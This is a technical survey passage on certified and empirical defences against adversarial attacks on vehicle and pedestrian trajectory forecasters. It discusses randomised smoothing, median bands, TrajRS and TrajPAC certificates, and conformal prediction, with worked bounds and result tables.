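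The lowest level of position noise reduced Trajectron++'s error under every attack on both datasets, and the lowest level of control noise did the same for ADAPT. These results are the strongest evidence for the method. However, the researchers identified these settings from the test results, so a new test would be needed to show that they also work on other roads.

It isn't clear whether the attacks were computed against the smoothed forecasters or the original ones. If they were computed against the original ones, the results would show only that a perturbation made for one model loses its effect when noise is added, which is a much weaker claim. An attacker who knows about the smoothing would average the gradient over noisy copies of the history at each step. With 20 copies and 100 steps, this takes about 2,000 forward and backward passes per history, which is practical in a test. The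 smoothed forecasters' errors also barely changed as the attack limit grew, which could reflect either real robustness or a weak attack. The 0.487 metres is therefore a lower bound on the error that an informed attacker could cause.

Another way to limit the loss of accuracy is to denoise the history before it reaches the forecaster. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) used a Wiener filter, which damps the frequencies where noise dominates. The forecaster then receives something close to an ordinary history and needs no retraining. The 2025 version of the paper uses a diffusion model instead. They mainly wanted to obtain certificates from smoothing, and they tested the method on pedestrians, not vehicles.

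### Averaging paths or pooling them

After running the forecaster on noisy copies of the input, the defender has to combine the outputs. A majority vote over labels is enough for an image classifier. The natural equivalent for a forecaster is to average the trajectories, but averaging a path that goes straight with one that turns can produce a useless diagonal across the corner, which probabilistic forecasting was meant to avoid.

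Averaging the forecasts made from noisy copies of a car's history can produce a path that appears in none of them. For example, suppose a car is in the left lane of a two-lane road, where each lane is 3.7 metres wide. Of 20 noisy copies of its history, 12 lead to a forecast that it will stay in that lane and 8 to a forecast that it will move to the right lane. The two forecast final positions are 1.85 metres either side of the line between the lanes, and the average of all 20 is 0.37 metres to the left of it. A car 1.7 metres wide would straddle the line there, so a planner might treat both lanes as blocked.

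Pooling keeps all 20 outcomes and passes on a forecast of 60 percent left and 40 percent right. If the forecaster outputs several samples or a mixture for each copy, the pool contains all of them and directly approximates the smoothed distribution p̃.

ADE can fail to distinguish the pooled forecast from the path on the line. Suppose that 60 percent of such cars stay in their lane and 40 percent change. At the final position, both forecasts have an expected mean error of 1.78 metres, but the energy score is 0.89 metres for the pooled forecast and 1.78 metres for the path on the line. A study that reports only ADE could therefore rate a path that no driver would follow as highly as the correct distribution.

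Averaging can even make ADE look better for reasons unrelated to robustness. By the triangle inequality, the error of an average path is never larger than the average error of the individual paths:

‖(1/n) Σᵢ ŷᵢ − y‖ ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖ŷᵢ − y‖

If one forecast ends 1 metre to the left of the true position and another 1 metre to the right, their average has no error. Within a single mode, this is a real improvement in the point forecast, but it would happen even without an attack. A comparison with the average of the same number of samples from the unaltered history could separate this improvement from any protection against the attack.

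The median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, and in the two-lane example it correctly lands in the left lane. Bahari and colleagues compared the two, computing the median separately for each coordinate at each step. A median computed this way doesn't solve the problem in two dimensions. Suppose a third of the forecasts at a junction end 30 metres straight ahead, a third end 10 metres ahead and 20 to the left, and a third end 10 metres ahead and 20 to the right. The median is 10 metres ahead and 0 to the side, which is in the middle of the junction and 20 metres from each of the three endpoints.

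Bahari and colleagues avoid mixing modes by selecting, for each noisy copy, the one of the k predicted paths nearest the true future, and aggregating only the selected paths. This is a legitimate way to measure best-of-k error, but a car on the road cannot do it because the true future is not yet known.

In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues pool the samples from all the noisy copies and cluster them with K-medoids. A medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the other members, so it is always a path the forecaster produced. In the two-lane example, two medoids give one path in each lane. If the defender also keeps the share of samples in each cluster, the planner also receives the 60 and 40 percent shares.

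With 20 medoids, the effect of smoothing on clean accuracy depended on the forecaster. On the ETH/UCY pedestrian data, Trajectron++ had a best-of-20 ADE of 0.29 metres without smoothing and 0.26 to 0.28 metres with it, across noise levels from 0.1 to 1 metre. The error of MemoNet, which predicts by recalling similar past movements, rose from 0.21 metres to 0.23 at the 0.1-metre noise level and 0.59 at the 1-metre level. AgentFormer's error fell from 0.28 metres to 0.14 at the 0.1-metre level but rose to 0.41 at the 1-metre level.

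Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvements to clustering, which makes stray predictions less frequent. The number of samples probably helps too. They used 10,000 noisy copies with 20 predictions each, so the smoothed forecaster selects its 20 paths from 200,000, while the original draws only 20. Representative paths from a pool that large should cover the possible futures better even without added noise. Clustering 200,000 samples from the unaltered history would show how much of AgentFormer's gain comes from the larger pool.

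Clustering doesn't always help, though. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, the diffusion model MID's error rose from 5.87 to 8.56 pixels with the least noise, but only to 5.94 with the most. If the noise itself had caused the increase, more noise should have made it larger.

When the number of clusters is small, medoids can leave out a rare but dangerous path. For example, a path in which a car cuts across with 2 percent probability may end up in a cluster whose medoid is a path that stays in the lane. The full pool would keep the dangerous path, but also every false path that the attack produced.

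## What can be guaranteed about a distribution of futures?

When PGD fails to find a damaging perturbation, a better attack may still find one. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can break a stated property of the forecast. For a probabilistic forecaster, the property might be that the median path stays inside a certain band, or that most sampled futures stay close to the true one.

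Most certificates for forecasters come from randomised smoothing. They apply only to the smoothed forecaster and prove nothing about the original one.

### The inequality behind the certificates

Take any yes-or-no statement about a forecast, such as "the car ends up in the left lane". Let p be its probability over the added noise and the forecaster's own draws. An attacker who shifts the history by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so p can't change arbitrarily. If every coordinate receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the new probability p′ satisfies

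Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖δ‖ is the 2-norm. With ‖δ‖/σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.5 can fall to 0.31 or rise to 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.78. This holds for any forecaster, however it works inside.

The bound also applies when the history changes because the vehicle really moved differently. If the smoothed forecaster gives a right turn a probability of 0.1, a real change in the driving with ‖δ‖ = σ can raise that to 0.39 at most, however clearly the driver is turning. Provably limiting a smoothed forecaster's sensitivity to attacks therefore limits its sensitivity to small but meaningful movements equally.

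Median smoothing turns this inequality into a bound in metres. The defender takes one coordinate of the predicted path and uses its median over the noisy copies. If q_u(X) is the value that a fraction u of those outputs fall below, then for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R,

q_{Φ(−R/σ)}(X) ≤ median(X + δ) ≤ q_{Φ(R/σ)}(X)

For R/σ = 0.5, the attacked median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original outputs. If those outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the band extends 25 centimetres on either side of the median. The band can be much wider if the outputs have several modes. In the earlier two-lane example, 60 percent of the noisy copies led to the left lane and 40 percent to the right. The 31st percentile is in the left lane and the 69th is in the right, so the band is 3.7 metres wide. With an 80–20 split, both percentiles would be in the left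 lane.

The bound holds in both directions, so a car that has only the attacked history can compute a band around that history that must contain the smoothed median for the true history.

Mean smoothing needs outputs with a known lower limit l and upper limit u. Writing m(X) for the mean over the noisy copies, the bounds are

l + (u − l) Φ((η − R)/σ) ≤ m(X + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) Φ((η + R)/σ)

with η = σ Φ⁻¹((m(X) − l)/(u − l)). Suppose the outputs can range from −10 to 10 metres and their mean is 0. At R/σ = 0.5, the mean may then move by up to 3.8 metres, even if every output was within a few centimetres of 0. The formula takes no account of how closely the outputs cluster, whereas the percentiles do.

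### Bounding the shift of the whole forecast

Yoon and colleagues, who define robustness by the Wasserstein distance between the clean and attacked forecasts, prove a bound on that distance. For each value r, "the forecast is below r" is a yes-or-no statement with probability G_X(r), so the inequality limits how much it can change. Adding up these changes over all r gives their Theorem 1, for a forecast of a single number:

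lim sup W₁(G_X, G_{X+δ}) / ‖δ‖ ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G_X(r))) dr, as ‖δ‖ → 0

Here φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the right-hand side is simply s/σ.

Suppose instead that the forecast has two possible endpoints 10 metres apart, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that σ is 0.25 metres. The bound is then about 11 metres of shift per metre of perturbation. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is only 1.1. The bound therefore allows an attacker to shift an uncertain forecast much further than a confident one with the same perturbation.

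Theorem 1 covers only the limit of very small perturbations. For a perturbation of 0.1 metres, the 0.8 can fall to 0.67 under the basic inequality. This is a shift of 1.3 metres, slightly more than the 1.1 metres calculated from the theorem's slope. Yoon and colleagues also prove that W₁ ≤ C‖δ‖ for perturbations of any size, provided that the forecaster's mean and variance have fixed limits. But the constant C from their proof can be very large. It is about 550 for a nuScenes history of eight coordinates, with σ = 0.25 metres and forecasts that always lie within 50 metres of the origin, so the proof would allow a 1-centimetre perturbation to shift the forecast by 5.5 metres. They point out that C can be reduced by choosing it more carefully.

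Like the definition, both results treat each step separately. They also treat each coordinate separately.

The experiments used DeepAR, a recurrent network that samples each future value in turn, and attacked its forecast for the last step. Attacks on the smoothed model drew their samples from that model, so the defence didn't benefit from an attack designed for another model. The table gives the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values, first without an attack and then with a perturbation of relative norm 1.0.

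| Data | Ordinary | Smoothed | Trained on noisy data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.036, 0.210 | 0.043, 0.192 | 0.022, 0.117 | 0.023, 0.099 |
| M4 competition, daily | 0.062, 0.376 | 0.065, 0.327 | 0.056, 0.219 | 0.055, 0.194 |
| Road traffic | 0.183, 0.435 | 0.229, 0.389 | 0.179, 0.378 | 0.213, 0.348 |
| Electricity use | 0.093, 0.403 | 0.093, 0.401 | 0.086, 0.306 | 0.086, 0.307 |

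Smoothing alone reduced the error under attack by 9 to 13 percent on three datasets and had no effect on the fourth, where the noise was weaker. Training on noisy data helped more on all four, although it comes with no certificate. Yoon and colleagues don't compute the value of any certificate, and one would have guaranteed almost nothing against these attacks. Three of the datasets used σ = 0.5, so ‖δ‖/σ is 2 and the inequality allows a probability of 0.5 to fall to 0.02.

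Smoothing the later inputs can limit how far a corrupted new observation shifts the forecast. In a test that doubled the latest exchange rate, smoothing reduced the relative disagreement between the old and new forecasts from 0.150 to 0.101, and training on noisy data reduced it to 0.036. When the observation was correct, smoothing raised the disagreement from 0.003 to 0.024. A theorem covers this case too, but its bound grows at each step because the model feeds its forecasts back in. If the constant is 2 at each step, the bound triples with every further step and exceeds 350,000 times the error in the observation by the twelfth.

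Liu and colleagues, who attack one series by altering others, extend smoothing to d series at once. If G and G_δ are the joint distribution functions of the smoothed forecast before and after the attack, then for any δ

sup |G(r) − G_δ(r)| ≤ (√d/σ) ‖δ‖

This bound limits how much probability can move but not how far, so the affected probability could move to a future any number of metres away. The bound also becomes trivial once ‖δ‖ reaches σ/√d, because no probability can change by more than 1. With the paper's ten series and σ = 0.1, that happens at a relative norm of 0.03. The factor √d isn't necessary, since the basic inequality gives a limit of 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1 for any number of series, which is 13 percentage points at the same perturbation.

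In their tests, smoothing often did worse than adversarial training, even though only smoothing comes with a proof. On traffic data, an attack that could alter every series except its two targets raised the quantile loss, which measures the error of the predicted quantiles, from 0.23 to 0.46. Smoothing reduced the loss to 0.42, while adversarial training, in which a second network learned to generate the perturbations, reduced it to 0.20. The ranking reversed for Informer, a deterministic forecaster. Its squared error under a similar attack was 1.31 without a defence, 0.81 with smoothing and 2.18 with adversarial training.

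### Checking a forecaster through a linear model

*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the original forecaster instead of a smoothed one. It studies pedestrians and allows an attacker to move every coordinate of every person's history by up to 3 centimetres. A forecaster is "label robust" if its error stays below 1 metre for all such histories. It is "purely robust" if every prediction from an altered history stays within half a metre of something the forecaster could have predicted from the original history. Pure robustness can be checked without knowing the true future.

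The check works as follows.

1. Draw thousands of perturbed histories at random from the allowed range, run the forecaster on each, and record the error of the best of 20 predictions.
2. Fit a linear function of the history to these errors, choosing the one with the smallest margin λ such that every recorded error lies within λ of it.
3. Find the largest value of the linear function over the allowed range, which is easy for a linear function, and add λ.
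4. If the result is below the threshold, return "yes". Otherwise look for a perturbation that really breaks the threshold, and return "no" or "unknown".

If the number of samples K satisfies

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

where T is the number of past positions and N the number of neighbours, then with confidence 1 − η at most a fraction ε of random perturbations give an error outside the margin. With ε = η = 0.01 and eight past positions, a pedestrian on their own needs about 4,300 samples, and one with five neighbours needs about 20,000. A first round that identifies the most influential coordinates reduces the second number.

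An attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random, so the 1 percent that the guarantee excludes can include the ones that do the most damage. Suppose that damage grows with the sum of the shifts in all 16 coordinates of one pedestrian's history. The largest possible sum is 48 centimetres, but 99 percent of random perturbations stay below 16 centimetres. The excluded 1 percent would then contain every perturbation with more than a third of the maximum effect. Step 3 is meant to cover these cases by extending the linear function to the edge of the range. That works if the forecaster's error is nearly linear there, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

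The check was fairly reliable in practice. PGD found no counterexample against Trajectron++ or AgentFormer in any case that had received a "yes". For one pedestrian, with an allowed shift of 3 centimetres, the upper bound on MemoNet's error was 0.98 metres, and the largest error in the samples was 0.81. With a shift of 10 centimetres, the bound was 1.49 metres, and an attack built from the linear model reached 1.19, compared with a maximum of 1.14 in the random samples. The coefficients also showed which inputs mattered, usually the pedestrian's own latest positions but sometimes a neighbour's.

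### Certified bands around a path

Bahari and colleagues apply the mean and median bounds to pedestrian forecasters. Mean smoothing requires limits on the output, which a predicted position doesn't naturally have. They run the forecaster on the whole training set, record the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate, and clamp all later predictions to that range. Clamping ensures that the model satisfies the theorem, but it may distort a correct forecast for an unusual scene. Median smoothing needs no limits and gave considerably smaller bands. They suggest this is because scattered outputs affect the mean more, though the mean formula's dependence on the full range probably contributes too.

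The guarantee covers perturbations with a 2-norm of up to 0.1 metres. It is computed from 100 noisy copies, with noise levels σ from 0.08 to 0.4 metres. More noise makes the band narrower and the forecast less accurate. With unlimited noise, the forecaster would always give the same prediction, so the band would have zero width.

Their denoiser improves this trade-off. The theorem still applies because it treats the denoiser and forecaster as one function. At a final error of 1.2 metres, the Wiener filter reduced the half-width of the final band from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

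The table gives results for three forecasters with the median. The certified error is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the band. The certified collision rate is the share of scenes in which a neighbour's true path enters the band.

| Forecaster | Final error, original and smoothed (m) | Certified final error (m) | Collision rate, smoothed and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
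| D-Pool | 1.14, 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0%, 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14, 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3%, 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12, 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6%, 57% |

A perturbation of 10 centimetres or less can therefore raise the final error to at most about 2 metres. The collision figures are also upper limits, probably loose ones, because a band may contain a neighbour even if no allowed perturbation sends the predicted path there. A planner that avoided the whole band would still have to react in about half of the scenes.

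These results are for one prediction per history, with noise added to only one person. Adding noise to everyone in the scene, to certify against changes to any of them, widened EqMotion's band from 0.99 to 1.21 metres. With 20 predictions per history, the certificate applies to the one closest to the true future, and the half-width falls to 0.51 metres.

Bahari and colleagues estimate the percentiles from 100 draws and treat them as exact, so these guarantees don't account for sampling error. For R/σ = 0.5, the upper edge is about the 69th of the 100 sorted outputs. Covering the true percentile with 95 percent confidence would require about the 78th, and covering all 24 coordinates at once with the same confidence would require a higher one still. The published bands are therefore somewhat too narrow to count as strict guarantees.

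### Certifying that predictions stay close to the truth

In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues certify a yes-or-no property. For one noisy copy of the history, the property holds if the best of k predictions lies within a distance s of the true future. In a stricter version, all predictions must lie within s. If the property holds with probability p over the noise, the certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

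By the basic inequality, the probability under an attack of size ‖δ‖ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is at least 1/2 when ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

For a given scene, the algorithm goes through these steps.

1. Make n noisy copies of all the histories in the scene and draw predictions from each.
2. Choose a representative path from the pool. For the best-of-k version, this is whichever of k medoids is closest to the true future. For the strict version, it is the single medoid of all the samples.
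3. Count the copies for which the property holds. In the strict version, the algorithm draws 1,000 predictions per copy and accepts the copy if it can be confident that at least 99 percent of all possible draws are within s. In practice, no more than one of the 1,000 may miss.
4. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound on p.
5. If that bound is one half or less, or the representative path is farther than s from the true future, return "cannot certify". Otherwise return the path and R.

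The strict version used σ = 0.3 metres, n = 1,000 and a significance level of 0.001. The table gives the certified radii for one pedestrian, in metres.

| Forecaster | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The repeated 0.73 is the largest value the test can return. Even if all 1,000 copies pass, p could be slightly below 1. The lower end of a two-sided 99.9 percent confidence interval is

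p = 0.0005^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9924

so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.43 and R is 0.3 × 2.43 = 0.73 metres. (The paper describes a one-sided bound, which would give 0.74.) The figure depends on the noise level and the number of copies, so it can't show whether Trajectron++ is more robust than MID. With 10,000 copies, the maximum would be 0.95 metres, and with a million it would be 1.30. The lower values for AgentFormer and MemoNet do reflect the models, though only for one pedestrian.

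The thresholds are also loose. A forecast that a pedestrian will stand still has an ADE of 1.95 metres if the person walks at 0.75 m/s, so it would pass at s = 2. At s = 5, the same forecast would pass even if the person walked at 1.9 m/s, a very brisk pace.

Zhang and colleagues tested the best-of-20 version on 500 scenes from each of two datasets, using 10,000 noisy copies per scene. The share of scenes with a certificate fell gradually as the required radius grew, then dropped to zero at the maximum radius that σ and n allow. Before that drop, the certified share stayed above the share of scenes in which the unsmoothed model withstood PGD. Since PGD can only overestimate a model's robustness, this is good evidence that smoothing helped.

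### What the certificates are worth on the road

At the edge of the certified radius, TrajRS guarantees only that half of the noisy copies still have the property, and the other half may be badly wrong. For a scene with the maximum radius of 0.73 metres, at least 89 percent of the copies remain safe at half that distance. To guarantee that 90 percent remain safe, a defender could certify a radius of only 0.34 metres.

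The guarantee doesn't cover the path that the algorithm returns either. Step 5 compares that path with the truth only for the unaltered history. Suppose that, under attack, 51 percent of the sampled endpoints lie 2 metres from the true position, split equally among three evenly spaced directions, and the other 49 percent lie together at a point 3 metres from it. More than half are within the 2-metre threshold, but the medoid is the endpoint 3 metres away, because it has the smallest total distance to the rest. The median bounds, by contrast, apply to the path that the forecaster outputs.

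Some certificates also require information that a moving car doesn't have.

| Certificate | Needs the true future? | Noisy or perturbed copies per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, shift of the distribution | No | 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *TrajPAC* | For label robustness only | 7,000 to 42,000 |
| Bahari and colleagues, bands | For the best of 20 only | 100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *TrajRS* | Yes | 1,000 or 10,000 |

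A certificate that requires the true future is useful only for comparing forecasters on recorded data. This applies even to the strict TrajRS version, which does not pick a best prediction but still measures every distance from the true future.

The radii are small once an attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over the whole history. A 2-norm of 0.73 metres over 16 coordinates allows 18 centimetres per coordinate, or 7 centimetres if the attacker also alters five neighbours. A steady sideways drift that reaches half a metre over eight positions has a norm of 0.85 metres, which exceeds the largest radius in the table. Bahari and colleagues' limit of 0.1 metres allows just over 2 centimetres per coordinate.

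Attacks on vehicle forecasters often use a budget of 1 metre per coordinate. On a nuScenes history, that allows a perturbation with a norm of up to 2.83 metres. Certifying a perturbation that large with 1,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 1.16 metres, even if every copy passed. Noise of that size would add an error of about 3.3 m/s to the speed calculated from two successive positions. The certified set also includes jagged histories that no car could drive, so a proof restricted to drivable histories might certify larger perturbations.

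Computation is less of an obstacle for the bands. Bahari and colleagues processed 100 copies in under 0.1 seconds on one graphics card. With 100 copies, TrajRS would have a maximum radius of 0.44 metres, 60 percent of its maximum with 1,000. But the strict version draws a million predictions for a single pedestrian. Diffusion models are even slower. Drawing 10,000 samples from MID would have taken about 20 hours on the desktop computer used in the *TrajPAC* tests.

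### Conformal prediction

Smoothing certificates limit how far a forecast can move. Conformal prediction instead gives a region that contains the true future with a chosen probability. The defender runs the forecaster on n calibration scenes that it did not train on and records its errors. The radius q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest of these errors, and then

P(‖Y − ŷ‖ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − a

With 1,000 scenes and a = 0.1, q is the 901st smallest error. The method suits probabilistic forecasters because the recorded error can be the distance from the true future to the nearest of K predictions, which makes the region a set of K discs. The method needs the true future only for the calibration scenes, so the car can use the region while driving.

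The guarantee assumes that the new scene comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenes, and an attack breaks this assumption. If calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 3.3 metres, so that q is 3 metres, an attack that adds 2 metres to every error reduces coverage from 90 to 30 percent. Bahari and colleagues point out that a conformal guarantee depends on the noise in the calibration inputs, whereas a smoothing certificate holds for any perturbation within its radius.

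*Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Neural Network Models* (He, 2024) presents an attack on trajectory forecasters that use conformal prediction. The attack causes harmful errors while still satisfying the assumption behind the coverage guarantee, and it needs no hand-picked false target. In simulation, the errors had severe consequences for driving. Serious failures can occur even when average coverage is valid. If an attacker appears in one scene in 100 and the true future always falls outside the predicted region there, overall coverage drops only from 90 to 89 percent, which would be hard to detect with ordinary monitoring.

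Adversarially robust versions of conformal prediction enlarge the region to allow for the worst perturbation, and smoothing can supply the margin. Suppose the defender calibrates a median-smoothed forecaster and obtains a radius of 3 metres. If the certified band extends 0.8 metres from the current forecast, the forecast for the true history is at most 0.8 metres away. By the triangle inequality, a region of radius 3.8 metres around the current forecast then covers the true future with at least the original probability, for any perturbation within R. This guarantee holds when the attacker falsifies sensor data. If the attacker actually drives the altered path, the future may change too, and neither the calibration scenes nor the certificate limits how much.
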